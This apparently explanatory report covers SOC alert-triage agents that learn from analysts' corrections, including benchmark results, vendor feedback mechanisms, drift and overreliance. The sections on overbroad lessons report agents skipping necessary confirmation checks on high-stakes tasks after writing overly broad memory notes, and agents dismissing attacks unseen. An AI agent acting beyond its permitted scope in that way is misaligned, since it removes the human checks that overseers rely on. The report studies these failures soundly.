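# Adapting deployed AI agents through human feedback, and the risks of drift and overreliance

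## What these agents do and how feedback changes them

Many organisations use AI agents to sort the warnings that their security tools and staff produce. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that gathers evidence with tools and takes or proposes actions without step-by-step instruction. The people who work with it correct its mistakes in plain language, and the agent then handles later cases in a way that suits the organisation better. Most of the evidence on this practice comes from computer security, with some from coding agents and other monitoring work.

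An invented example of a reported email shows the cycle, and commercial products such as Microsoft's triage agent follow much the same steps. An employee receives a message about enrolling for next year's health benefits. It comes from an outside address, sets a deadline and asks the reader to sign in. The employee reports it, which creates an alert. The agent then reads the text, looks up the sender's domain, checks where the link leads and finds out which colleagues received the same message. It concludes that the email is phishing, a message that imitates a trusted sender to steal a password or plant malicious software, and leaves the alert open for a person.

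In the simplest form of the feedback loop, an analyst opens an alert, recognises the company that runs the firm's benefits scheme, and changes the agent's verdict to harmless. The analyst writes in the box for reasons that enrolment notices from this domain are genuine because the firm hired that provider in the spring. The agent turns the explanation into a lesson, a rule that it stores and consults in later cases. When somebody else reports a similar notice the next morning, the agent finds the lesson, weighs it with the other evidence and closes the alert.

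The analyst belongs to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. Alert triage means deciding whether an alert or a reported email is a real threat, and in most SOCs the most junior analysts do it. Escalating an alert means passing it to a person as a possible threat, while auto-closing it means resolving it as harmless without a person reviewing it.

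The analyst could correct the agent only because it had escalated the email. If it had instead closed a real phishing message, the alert would have left the queue and probably nobody would have corrected the mistake. Corrections made during ordinary work therefore come mostly from alerts the agent escalated unnecessarily, and they mostly teach it to close more alerts.

### Why the agent needs local knowledge

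The text of the benefits email was not enough to determine whether it was an attack, because the same text would have been an attack if sent to a firm with a different provider.

Security alerts in general have this property. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They could sort alerts by cause for the last two of those years, and at least 49% were benign triggers, meaning the detection rule had fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Outside companies hired to test the centre's defences set off 2.7 million alerts. Another 1.4 million came from a rule meant to catch machines that an attacker has taken over. Most of these were set off by websites with outside domain names running on the centre's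 own machines, which host sites for joint projects with other institutions. Log-ins from abroad were also weak evidence of an attack, since many legitimate users work in other countries.

Much of this knowledge was undocumented. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 separate days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up and never documented. Two of the centre's analysts had to help the researchers sort the alerts, and even then almost a quarter remained unexplained. Local knowledge also mattered in an experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015). According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), general expertise helped people detect attacks in a simulated system, but knowledge of the particular network did more to improve the accuracy of their decisions.

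Standards also change over time. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an alert about a warning sign, such as a web address that attackers have used. Analysts rightly escalate the alert at first, but once the organisation blocks that address at the edge of its network, they should dismiss it. An agent that still follows the earlier practice will then be wrong, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

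Chen and colleagues also measured the effect of local tuning, using real alerts from a large company's SOC. On 100 alerts about stolen password data, an agent without local instructions agreed with the company's analysts only 22% of the time, because it escalated almost everything. After the researchers' system rewrote the agent's instructions based on the analysts' past decisions, agreement on those alerts rose to 91% and the agent missed no threats. On 150 later alerts, the tuned agent's agreement fell to 54%, about the same as the untuned agent's, but it still missed no threats, while the untuned agent missed 17% of them. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that the new instructions suited the first 100 alerts too closely.

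The correct answer in that experiment was whatever the company's analysts had decided. More generally, an agent that learns from corrections learns the organisation's standard, including any mistakes and disagreements among the people who apply it.

### Counting errors when threats are rare

Triage can go wrong in two ways. A missed threat is a real threat judged harmless (a false negative, in statistical language), and a false alarm is a harmless item judged a threat (a false positive). Suppose that employees report 1,000 emails, of which 10 are real threats, and that the agent produces these results:

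| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 8 | 30 (false alarms) | 38 |
| Agent closes | 2 (missed threats) | 960 | 962 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real threats that the agent judges to be threats, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of items judged to be threats that are real threats, here 8 out of 38, or 21%. The base rate is the share of all items that are real threats, here 1%.

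Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 96.8%. An agent that closed every email unread would score higher, with 990 of 1,000 verdicts right (99%), but would catch no threats. When threats are rare, harmless emails dominate the total, so accuracy mostly measures how readily the agent closes emails. The share of closed emails that are harmless has the same weakness. It is 99.8% in the table, even though the agent missed a fifth of the threats.

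Real base rates are low, though how low depends on the source of the alerts. Microsoft says that at least 9 in 10 of the emails users report are harmless bulk mail or spam. Only 0.01% of the network alerts that Yang and colleagues studied were connected to a successful attack. At that base rate, even a very good agent has low precision. If one alert in 10,000 is real, and the agent catches every real one while wrongly escalating just 1% of the harmless ones, analysts still receive about 100 false alarms for each threat. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes neglecting this arithmetic, known as the base-rate fallacy, as a main driver of alert fatigue, the decline in analysts' attention under a constant stream of alerts that reveal no threat.

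A SOC will usually accept many false alarms to avoid missing one threat, because a missed threat may leave an intruder active inside the network, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

### How well agents triage alerts

Two benchmarks from 2026 tested agents on triage without any local corrections, so they show roughly how well an agent performs on its first day in an organisation. Their results differ greatly, largely because the agents were given different tasks.

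*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduced SIABench, a benchmark that gives the agent an alert and a recording of the network traffic behind it. On 100 alerts, half of them attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the right verdict 98% of the time. It scored 97.1% on a second set of 35, but missed one of the only five attacks in that set. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 96% and 88.6%. It caught all 50 attacks in the larger set but raised four false alarms. The agents did better at this triage than at 25 longer investigations, where they had to work out what an attacker had done. The best model answered every question correctly in only eight of those investigations.

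GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts in the two sets, but that is a small sample. An agent that wrongly escalated 3.7% of harmless alerts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on 80. At the research centre in Illinois, which received at least 24,000 alerts a day, that rate would mean nearly 900 false alarms daily.

ALERT-BENCH is closer to an analyst's work, because the agent starts with only the alert and has to search the organisation's logs for evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) used it to test five common agent designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which were part of attacks. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. Many of the misses occurred because the agents treated an empty search as evidence that the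 alert was harmless. One widely used design, which alternates between reasoning and searching, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something.

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own design, AIDA, in which one part proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third decides. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. On the same alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225, or 3.1%, with a precision of 94.8%. In a second scenario of 337 alerts, about 6% of them attacks, it missed one attack in 20. The way an organisation builds its agent can evidently matter as much as the model it uses.

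In three of AIDA's seven misses, the log line was identical, apart from the time and a process number, to one that harmless activity had produced elsewhere in the data. An agent can tell such cases apart only with information from outside the line, and Tsegai and colleagues suggest account roles, the machine's purpose and records of approved maintenance. An analyst's correction can supply this kind of information.

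The same experiment shows the risk of judging an agent by how much work it saves. Of the five common designs, the one that sent the fewest alerts to people (8.5% of the total) missed 54.2% of the attacks.

Newer models have replaced the ones tested in both benchmarks, and current agents may well do better, but recent work gives no reason to expect that the errors have gone. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) found that a language model in a simulated company network dismissed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks.

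### Verification, overreliance and drift

With errors of this size, somebody has to check the agent's work. Verification means that a person checks the agent's output against the evidence, such as by opening the email, looking at the real sender, and seeing where the link goes. Reading the agent's summary and clicking approve is not verification, even if both leave the same entry in the log.

Overreliance means accepting an agent's output more often than its accuracy warrants. A person who accepts nearly everything from an agent that is nearly always right may therefore be behaving sensibly. People in SOCs relied too heavily on their tools well before language models arrived. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts under a steady flow of low-value alerts start to skim by severity and to trust the severity score that the tool assigns. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion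 Detection False Alarm Rate* reviews an experiment in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as the proportion of such emails fell. The same difficulty applies to checking the alerts that a good agent closes, because very few of them are threats.

Drift is a growing gap between an agent's behaviour and what its operators need. It happens when the agent changes (through a new lesson or a new model), when the world changes (attackers switch methods), or when the standard changes (through a decision to block an address).

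Overreliance and drift can make each other worse. Suppose the agent in the benefits example does well for six months. The override rate (the share of reviewed decisions that people change) falls, and the analysts' manager takes this as a reason to review less. In the autumn the firm moves to a different benefits provider, and nobody thinks of the old lesson. Then an attacker breaks into the first provider's mail system and sends out enrolment notices. Employees report them, but the agent still holds the lesson and closes the reports. Analysts never see these reports, so they don't write corrections. The override rate stays low, which makes reviewing even less seem more justified.

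Careless approval can also harm the agent more directly. Some methods, including Chen and colleagues', update the agent using analysts' recorded decisions. If the analysts only clicked approve, those records copy the agent's own verdicts, and the update trains the agent on its own mistakes.

Fewer corrections and more approvals may therefore mean that the agent has improved or that analysts have stopped checking its decisions, and a manager cannot tell which from the override rate. To find out, people have to judge a random sample of the agent's decisions from scratch, including alerts it closed by itself.

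## How a plain-language correction becomes a change in behaviour

After the analyst in the benefits example wrote one sentence, the agent closed the next enrolment notice without help. Several steps link the correction to the change in behaviour, and products differ in how many of them a person controls. Microsoft has documented every step for the triage agent in Defender, its security software. *What's new in Microsoft Defender XDR at Secure 2025* (Lee, 2025) introduced the agent as the Phishing Triage Agent. In March 2026 Microsoft extended it to alerts about user accounts and cloud systems and renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent.

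### From a changed verdict to a stored lesson

When the agent finishes with an alert, it displays a card with its verdict and the main evidence, and the analyst can open a diagram of the steps it took. An analyst who disagrees picks a new verdict from a menu and types a reason.

By default, Microsoft logs the analyst's reason for auditing, and the agent doesn't use it unless the analyst also selects an option to teach the agent. Clicking Save alone corrects that one alert but doesn't change how the agent handles later ones. One argument for this default is that many explanations apply to a single email, and an analyst in a hurry should be able to fix a verdict without setting a rule for the whole firm. But it also means that the number of corrections in the log overstates how much analysts have taught the agent.

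If the analyst chooses to teach it, the agent rewrites the analyst's words as a lesson and displays the draft, which can differ from the original in ways that matter later. A draft of the benefits lesson might keep the provider's domain but drop the contract, and then nothing in the agent's memory would connect the rule to the event that will eventually make it wrong. Microsoft also ties each piece of feedback to the verdict the analyst chose, even if the text never mentions a verdict. The agent can therefore treat a loose remark about a sender as a reason to close similar emails.

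At this stage the agent also runs what Microsoft calls "basic safety checks". It turns down feedback of a kind it cannot use and feedback unrelated to the email on the screen. It also stops if the new feedback contradicts earlier feedback on a similar email. The analyst can then look up the earlier entry by its number and either reword the new feedback or have the old entry rejected.

Neither check compares the lesson with the facts. If the analyst is wrong about who runs the benefits scheme, the lesson still passes because it is relevant and contradicts nothing. A colleague who knows better and submits the opposite will then get an error message from the conflict check. Anyone with the same permissions as the agent can teach it, but only a security administrator can reject a stored lesson, so the colleague may have to find an administrator before the right answer can be stored.

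The analyst then reads the draft and decides whether to save it. Microsoft tells analysts to always check that the lesson matches what they meant. The preview shows the lesson's wording but doesn't list the past emails whose verdicts it would have changed; finding those requires a separate test. Microsoft's procedure also doesn't call for a second person, so whoever wrote the feedback can approve the lesson.

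Once the lesson is in memory, the agent retrieves it when a similar email arrives and treats it as "supporting evidence" alongside what it finds in the message. Unlike an ordinary mail filter, which applies a rule the same way every time, the agent can weigh the lesson against other evidence, so it could still classify an enrolment notice from the right domain as phishing if the notice links to a suspicious sign-in page. This flexibility also means that nobody can be certain the agent will follow a lesson in a given case.

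Microsoft doesn't explain how the agent decides that two emails are similar. If the match is too strict, analysts will have to repeat corrections, which is annoying but at least visible. If it is too loose, the lesson will affect emails that the analyst who wrote it never had in mind. Probably nobody will notice if the agent closes some of those wrongly.

Feedback is also limited in scope, according to Microsoft's documentation of May 2026. Analysts can give feedback only once per alert, so an analyst who wants to reword a lesson has to do it on a different alert. Feedback can teach only two verdicts, phishing or not malicious, and it works only for alerts about email and collaboration tools. The agent also triages dozens of kinds of cloud alert and three kinds of identity alert, and it explains those verdicts in the same way, but analysts cannot correct it with stored lessons. For example,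 they cannot teach it that a particular cloud alert comes from the firm's own nightly maintenance.

All the feedback appears on one management page, which shows the analyst's original text beside the lesson, along with the author's name, the date, and whether the lesson is in use. Removing the agent deletes the feedback, including any local knowledge the firm has not recorded elsewhere.

### Four places to keep a correction

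Microsoft's email agent stores corrections as lessons in its memory. An organisation could also put corrections in standing instructions, in a skill (a document of judgement rules, reasoning steps and tool instructions that an agent follows), or in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

| Where the correction sits | When it takes effect | Cases it touches | Can people read it? | How to undo it |
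|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of lessons | The next matching case | Those for which the agent retrieves it | Yes, entry by entry | Reject or delete the entry |
| Standing instructions | The next case after saving | All of them | Yes, as one text | Edit the text |
| Skill | The next task that calls for the skill | All cases of one kind | Yes, though it may be long | Restore the earlier document |
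| Model weights | After training, testing and release | Potentially all, including unrelated ones | No | Return to the earlier model or retrain |

A memory works well for facts about particular senders, machines or services, and people can sometimes add to it without correcting the agent first. In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud services running, an engineer can type "#remember" in the chat, followed by a fact such as which services the team owns. The agent searches these saved facts together with past incidents and uploaded documents, according to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*. Because the whole team shares the memory, one engineer's note can affect the answers everyone else gets, and Microsoft warns users not to save passwords or other secrets there.

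Standing instructions affect more cases, because the agent applies them to every one. Microsoft's triage agent for data loss prevention sorts alerts about sensitive information leaving an organisation into those that need attention and those that are less urgent. Staff write instructions in plain language, and the agent translates them into classification logic. Before anything takes effect, the agent lists the types of information it has recognised, the instructions it has inferred, and any parts it cannot support. Staff can deselect any inference they don't want and save the rest, which the agent then applies to all future alerts.

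A short instruction can change many verdicts this way. One of Microsoft's sample instructions lowers the priority of alerts whose files are PDFs or JPEG images. In many firms, that would cover most scanned contracts and payslips. The "Focus on" template carries another risk, because it raises the priority of whatever the user names and marks everything else as less urgent. A manager who used it to prioritise tax records would also lower the priority of medical ones, perhaps without realising it.

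A skill is broader than a single lesson but narrower than an instruction that applies to every task. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses skills in its AWS Ops Agent, formerly the DevOps Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems. Each skill is a folder containing a main text file and, optionally, reference documents and data. The agent loads a skill when it is relevant to the task. In an example from AWS, the agent follows a skill for slow databases and checks the alarms, then the connection figures, then the slow queries.

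This makes a skill the natural place for corrections about method. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often took an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. A firm could try to prevent this by adding a step to its investigation skill that requires the agent to check another data source before closing the alert. If the same rule were stored as a lesson about one alert, it might never come up again. However, steps in a procedure depend on one another, so changing one can affect cases unrelated to the original mistake. The firm also can't undo the change unless somebody kept the old version.

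Changing the model's weights takes far more material than a single sentence from an analyst. A developer has to collect many examples, train the model on them, test the result and release it. Training can also shift the model's answers on cases that no example covered. Nobody can find the sentence about the benefits provider in the weights or delete it by itself.

The corrections Microsoft documents for its triage agents change stored text and settings, not the model. Cost is one reason for this, and privacy is another. Many customers share the same underlying model, so training it on one firm's correction would affect all of them. In *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI*, Google Cloud promises not to use customers' data to train Google's foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath its products, without permission.

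### Why an agent with fixed weights still learns and drifts

A language model's answer depends on its weights and on the text it receives. For a triage agent, one can write this as

verdict = f(W, alert, instructions, skill, R(alert, memory))

Here W stands for the weights, f for the process that turns all these inputs into a verdict, and R for the retrieval step, which picks out the lessons in memory that match the alert. (The formula leaves out the evidence that the agent gathers with its tools, and the element of chance in a model's output.)

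Before the analyst's correction, when an enrolment notice arrives, R returns nothing and the agent judges the email from its text and links. After the correction, W is unchanged and the next notice may be identical, but R now returns a lesson. With the lesson added to its input, the model reaches a different verdict. The agent has learned in the practical sense that past cases change how it handles later ones.

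The agent can drift in the same way without retraining. For instance, when the firm changes its benefits provider, every term in the formula can stay the same while the correct verdict changes.

Adding a lesson to memory can also change verdicts that nobody meant to change. Suppose R returns at most five lessons, and exactly five in memory match an email about benefits. The weakest match warns of a look-alike domain that attackers have used. An analyst then adds a lesson on benefits emails that matches better. The warning is still in memory, and the management page would still list it as in use, but the model no longer receives it when judging that email.

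An agent's maker can also change whether customers' instructions take effect. Microsoft sells a separate triage agent for insider risk, the risk that employees leak or steal data. Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk alerts with Security Copilot and AI agents* explains how customers can adjust the agent's interpretation of alerts with custom instructions in plain language. But when Microsoft released the agent to all customers in late 2025, it temporarily disabled those instructions and told administrators that they had nothing to change, according to its *Data security alert triage agent generally available* (2025). A firm that had used instructions to set its priorities could have received different rankings for the same alerts, even though nobody on its staff had changed the agent.

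Switching to a newer model changes the weights W but leaves the stored text in place. The new model may apply an old lesson more literally than its predecessor did, or rely on it more relative to other evidence. To work out why an agent closed an alert last March, an investigator needs the model version and the instructions, skills and lessons in place at the time.

### What other agents store, and who decides

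Microsoft's email agent stores nothing until a person asks it to, but Datadog's Bits Investigation stores a memory after each investigation. Datadog's software monitors other companies' servers and applications, and Bits Investigation is an agent that looks for the cause when a monitor raises an alarm. Datadog's *Knowledge Sources* describes two kinds of memory. The automatic memory from each investigation contains the root cause the agent found and what it learned, and the agent retrieves it the next time the same monitor goes off. People add feedback memories when they tell the agent whether its conclusion was right.

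Positive feedback always creates a memory, but negative feedback creates one only if the person explains the problem in the chat. A single approving click can shape later investigations, even if the person who clicked hasn't checked the diagnosis. Automatic memories don't require even a click, so a wrong diagnosis can become the starting point for the next investigation of the same alarm. Engineers can view and delete memories, but somebody has to suspect that a memory is wrong before deleting it.

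AWS also lets its agent write guidance for itself. The agent reviews past investigations and turns recurring patterns into a "learned skill", which includes common errors and how to avoid them. AWS's *Learned Skills* explains that, when the agent has live access to a customer's systems, it tests each pattern against them. It states confirmed patterns with confidence, words unconfirmed ones cautiously, and leaves out those it has disproved. Microsoft's conflict check, by comparison, compares a new lesson only with earlier feedback. AWS's check works for facts the agent can test in those systems, such as whether it can query a certain account, but it would not reveal that a contract with a benefits provider had ended.

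Datadog's security agent, which investigates security alerts and marks each one benign or suspicious, has a simpler remedy for facts that go out of date. Datadog's *Bits Security Analyst* describes general instructions, which apply to all investigations, and entries of "situational context", which apply only in particular circumstances. Staff can switch each entry on or off and give it an expiry date. A firm could enter the benefits provider with the last day of the contract, or an outside team's security test with the day it finishes, and the agent would ignore the entry after that date. Microsoft documents no expiry date for the lessons in its email agent. Datadog's agent also has a feedback button, but Datadog doesn't explain what happens to the feedback, so a customer who wants a lasting change should write an entry.

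Microsoft's data loss agent also takes corrections to individual alerts, but through menus. The reviewer moves the alert to the other category and can add properties for the agent to use in future, such as the user involved, the type of sensitive information or the location of the file. The correction applies to the company policy that triggered the alert, unless the reviewer extends it to all policies. Because the reviewer sets the scope explicitly, the correction is less likely to be misread than free text, but the reviewer can't give a reason for it. Corrections from different administrators can still conflict. If one marks a user's alerts under a policy as less urgent and another marks an alert for the same user and policy as needing attention, the agent reports an error. The corrected alert keeps its old category until somebody runs the agent on it again.

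Google's triage agent has the most limited documented feedback channel of this group. Analysts can give each investigation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* helps refine how its Gemini model classifies threats. Google doesn't say whether a rating changes anything for the customer who gave it. Administrators can choose which alerts the agent investigates, for example by detection rule or log type, but the guide doesn't describe a way to record facts about the firm, such as that a certain sender is its benefits provider.

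### Claims of continuous improvement

Microsoft's promotional writing claims much more than these mechanisms support. When the company opened its email agent to customers for testing, its blog post *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025) said, "With every interaction, it becomes more accurate". The documentation contradicts this, since most interactions leave the agent's memory unchanged. Only those that end with a saved lesson can alter later verdicts, and a saved lesson can make them worse. The current product listing, *Security Alert Triage Agent*, still promises that feedback will "continuously improve accuracy over time".

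Datadog similarly describes its monitoring agent as "becoming more accurate and efficient with each investigation", and AWS describes its learned skills as "getting smarter over time". Datadog's agent stores something after every investigation, so its mechanism fits the claim better than Microsoft's does. But neither Datadog nor Microsoft supports its claim by comparing the agent's accuracy before and after it acquired its memories.

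Microsoft's published figures do not show how much customer feedback improves the agent. The company reports that its phishing agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone, but that figure measures the whole agent and does not isolate the effect of feedback. The performance page that customers see covers daily activity, the average time to triage an alert and the computing capacity used, all of which could improve while the agent's verdicts got worse.

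Stored guidance can help. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, it increased agreement with analysts, but the gain did not last. A firm has to measure whether its own lessons have improved its agent, and the result may differ between false alarms and missed threats.

The phishing agent learns mostly from unnecessary escalations, but the strongest reason to verify the emails it closes is to find missed threats. It could learn from hundreds of corrections and save its analysts a great deal of work while still missing as many attacks as it did on its first day. This casts doubt on Lee's claim, made when announcing the agent, that the feedback loop would reduce "the need for manual verification".

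## Writing corrections and deciding which to accept

An agent can learn only what the analyst writes down, which is often less than the analyst knows. In the benefits example, the analyst named the provider's domain and gave a reason for trusting it, but didn't write down when the rule would stop applying or what should make an email from that domain suspicious anyway.

### What a usable correction contains

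A correction should state the feature that decided the case, when that feature is decisive, and any exceptions. For the benefits notice, this takes three sentences. The deciding feature is the provider's domain. It is decisive if the contract is still running and the link leads to the provider's own site. One exception might be a message that asks for bank details, which the agent should escalate whoever sent it.

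Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, use a simple model to show what happens when a rule loses its condition. Suppose an action is right in context c₀ and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows the rule "act, in c₀" does no harm. If the rule is shortened to "act", the agent's rate of harmful actions rises from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that a later case x falls outside c₀. So if one in ten of the emails that match a lesson falls outside its proper conditions, the agent gets one in ten of those emails wrong, even though the lesson was right about the email that prompted it.

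Microsoft's guide to writing feedback pairs good examples with ones that are likely to fail. In one pair, the good version says that emails offering file sharing should come only from the firm's authorised provider, Contoso.com (a made-up company). The poor version refers to "our authorized providers" without naming them. Unless the agent can look up a list, it has to guess who they are, and it might accept a fake notice labelled as coming from the firm's approved service.

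Even the good version could cause errors. If clients share files through other services, the agent may classify all their emails as phishing. The rule also makes other senders suspect, but Contoso's emails could still be phishing, since an attacker can open an account with a genuine file-sharing service. An agent that took the rule to mean Contoso's emails are safe would close the attacker's email.

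Another of Microsoft's examples of poor feedback is "If the subject has a positive natural sentiment, it's legitimate." An analyst might write this after the agent escalated a cheerful invitation to the summer party. But attackers choose their own subject lines, and this feedback would also give the agent a reason to close a phishing email headed "Congratulations, your bonus is ready". The invitation was probably harmless because it came from the events team's account, not because its subject was cheerful.

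"Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing" is too broad and would flag the staff newsletter and every policy update from human resources. Microsoft warns of "an excessive number of true positives", presumably meaning phishing verdicts, since most of them would be false alarms. The better version describes an email that tells several employees to download an "important attachment" without saying what is in it.

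The mass-email lesson would fill the analysts' queue with false alarms, which they would see. The cheerful-subject lesson would lead the agent to close alerts it should escalate, and analysts would not see those mistakes. Lessons that lead the agent to close alerts therefore need stricter checks than lessons that lead it to escalate them.

### Lessons that spread too far

Researchers measured this problem before triage agents with memories were on sale. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (*RLVF*, 2024) gave a small language model 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some situations, such as an instruction to answer Python coding questions with code alone. They tested it on questions where the feedback applied, similar questions where it didn't (about C++ libraries, for instance), and unrelated questions.

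They scored how far the feedback changed the model's answers, with 0 meaning no change. When they put the feedback in the prompt and told the model to use it only where relevant, the score was 0.68 where the feedback applied, but also 0.50 where it didn't. Asking the model to reason about relevance first reduced the unwanted change to 0.25, but also reduced the wanted change to 0.40. Their own method retrained the model on generated examples of both cases, and scored 0.56 where the feedback applied and 0.15 where it didn't. Few SOCs will retrain a model for each correction, but they can still use near misses. For the benefits lesson, a near miss would be a notice from a look-alike domain.

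Larger models have the same weakness. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models stored preferences, such as a taste for jokes and emojis, and asked them to write formal messages to people like tax officials and loan officers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. Every model could recall all the preferences, so the errors came from deciding when to use them. An explicit instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences reduced these rates to 22% and 13%, and only slightly reduced the use of suitable ones. A SOC could easily try a similar instruction, but the result may not carry over because judging emails is very different from writing letters.

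Liang and colleagues studied agents that write their own notes, much as Microsoft's agent drafts its own lessons. During small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, a user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. A judge model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction. They then loaded the notes into new sessions with much higher stakes, such as changes to payments. Depending on the set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of these sessions, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without any memory, both did so less than 1% of the time.

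The wording of the notes was only part of the cause. When the agents instead received a transcript that kept all the circumstances of the original session, they still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of sessions. The notes that the judge rated broadest also didn't consistently do the most harm. An analyst who previews a lesson and finds its wording correct therefore can't assume that the agent will apply it correctly.

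Liang and colleagues also found that a complaint can shift an agent's overall judgement. After users described being hurt by feedback that had let errors through, the resulting notes led Opus 4.7 to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. An analyst's angry correction after a missed phishing email might similarly lead an agent to flag harmless emails.

A higher average score can hide this kind of damage. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns corrections into reusable rules. Simulated corrections to 299 questions raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77.9% to 84.9% on 1,201 new questions. But the system applied a rule learned for one group of questions to a neighbouring group of 17 questions about a class of cancer drugs, and its score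 on those 17 fell from 100% to 5.9%.

Lessons can also be too narrow. In *AIR* (2026), some of the safety rules that GPT-5 wrote for agents fitted their examples too closely, while others were too abstract to be much use. One remedy is to collect several mistakes before writing a rule, because a single case may not show whether the mistake recurs. *SynAct* (2026) does this by showing an expert all the collected cases at once and asking how many of them each type of failure explains. A SOC could do the same for corrections about method, but it needn't wait for more cases when the correction is a fact that someone can look up, such as who runs the benefits scheme.

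### Lessons the agent does not follow

Sometimes an agent doesn't use a correction at all. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After every wrong answer, a second model that knew the solution explained the error without revealing the answer. The models improved, then levelled off below the score they would have reached by using all the feedback. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7, failure to use clear feedback accounted for 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the test. Detailed explanations worked better than only telling the model its answer was wrong, by 27 percentage points for one model on competition mathematics.

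More recent results are better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback raised the share of issues that a large model fixed from 70% to 89%, and a small model's share from 26% to 53%. Both experiments, however, tested whether a model could fix the answer being corrected, whereas a triage agent has to apply the correction to a different email weeks later.

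Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested how well coding agents follow past corrections, using real ones from about two months of one person's work. Six models did 19 new tasks that contained 29 chances to repeat an old mistake. With no record of the corrections, they complied 31.6% of the time. A memory tool that retrieved past corrections raised this to 42.5%, and a full list of plain-language rules raised it to 55.0%. The best result, 70.1%, came from rules with explicit scope and criteria, together with a checker that compared the agent's work with them. Because the checker contributed to that result, better wording alone would probably achieve less.

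Correcting an agent whose instructions already contain a bad rule is harder still. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), researchers planted faulty rules in an agent's instructions, then showed an editing model the agent's failures and had it revise the instructions. Even when shown the kind of failures a rule caused, the editor neutralised that rule only 44% of the time. One rule made the agent write "five" instead of "5". The editor failed to fix it in all 12 attempts, and twice stated the rule more firmly. An analyst who finds a bad lesson should therefore get it rejected rather than write a second lesson to counteract it.

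### How well analysts explain their decisions

An agent that learned every correction would also learn the wrong ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning from language feedback, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, measured how good analysts' reasons are. They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases that had occurred there some weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes for all six and could use their usual tools, except AI. For each case, they judged whether the alarm was real and explained why in their own words.

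Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct (83%), but only 22 came with a valid explanation (37% of the correct decisions and 31% of the total). The gap was widest in a case where developers' computers set off alerts with traffic that a firewall rule specifically allowed. Eleven analysts gave the right verdict, but only one of them gave a valid reason. If the other ten had been correcting an agent, they would have taught it the right verdict with a vague, wrong or missing explanation.

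Some analysts' explanations only repeated the name of the alert. One wrote, "action was prevented, it is OK". Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain well. The best performers compared several log fields and looked up the machines in the SOC's asset database, which contained most of the information that others complained was missing. Weak explanations also appear in finished reports. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) discusses a SOC report that dismissed an alert with phrases such as "this poses no issue" and gave no details of the systems involved.

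The study is small, and deciding whether an explanation was valid took some judgement. The three graders initially agreed on 82% of the explanations. Analysts may also have known more than they managed to write in five minutes per case, so the results may underestimate their competence. An agent learning from their feedback would still have only the text.

The analysts also disagreed with each other, and on four of the six cases at least one gave the opposite verdict to the majority. In one of these cases, three of the 12 analysts called it a false alarm when an infected machine had tried to contact an attacker's server. If one of those three had handled the alert, the agent could have learned to close similar alerts. Analysts do not always disagree this much. In an earlier exercise that Moosmann and colleagues review, four analysts judged ten alerts each and got 36 of the 40 verdicts right.

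Even the correct answers can be uncertain. Moosmann and colleagues list a flood of Windows connection checks as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts made 54 correct decisions, not 60.

### Wrong labels and different tolerances for risk

Some disagreements have a factual answer that somebody can check, such as whether the firm has a contract with the benefits provider. An analyst who gets this wrong gives the agent a wrong label.

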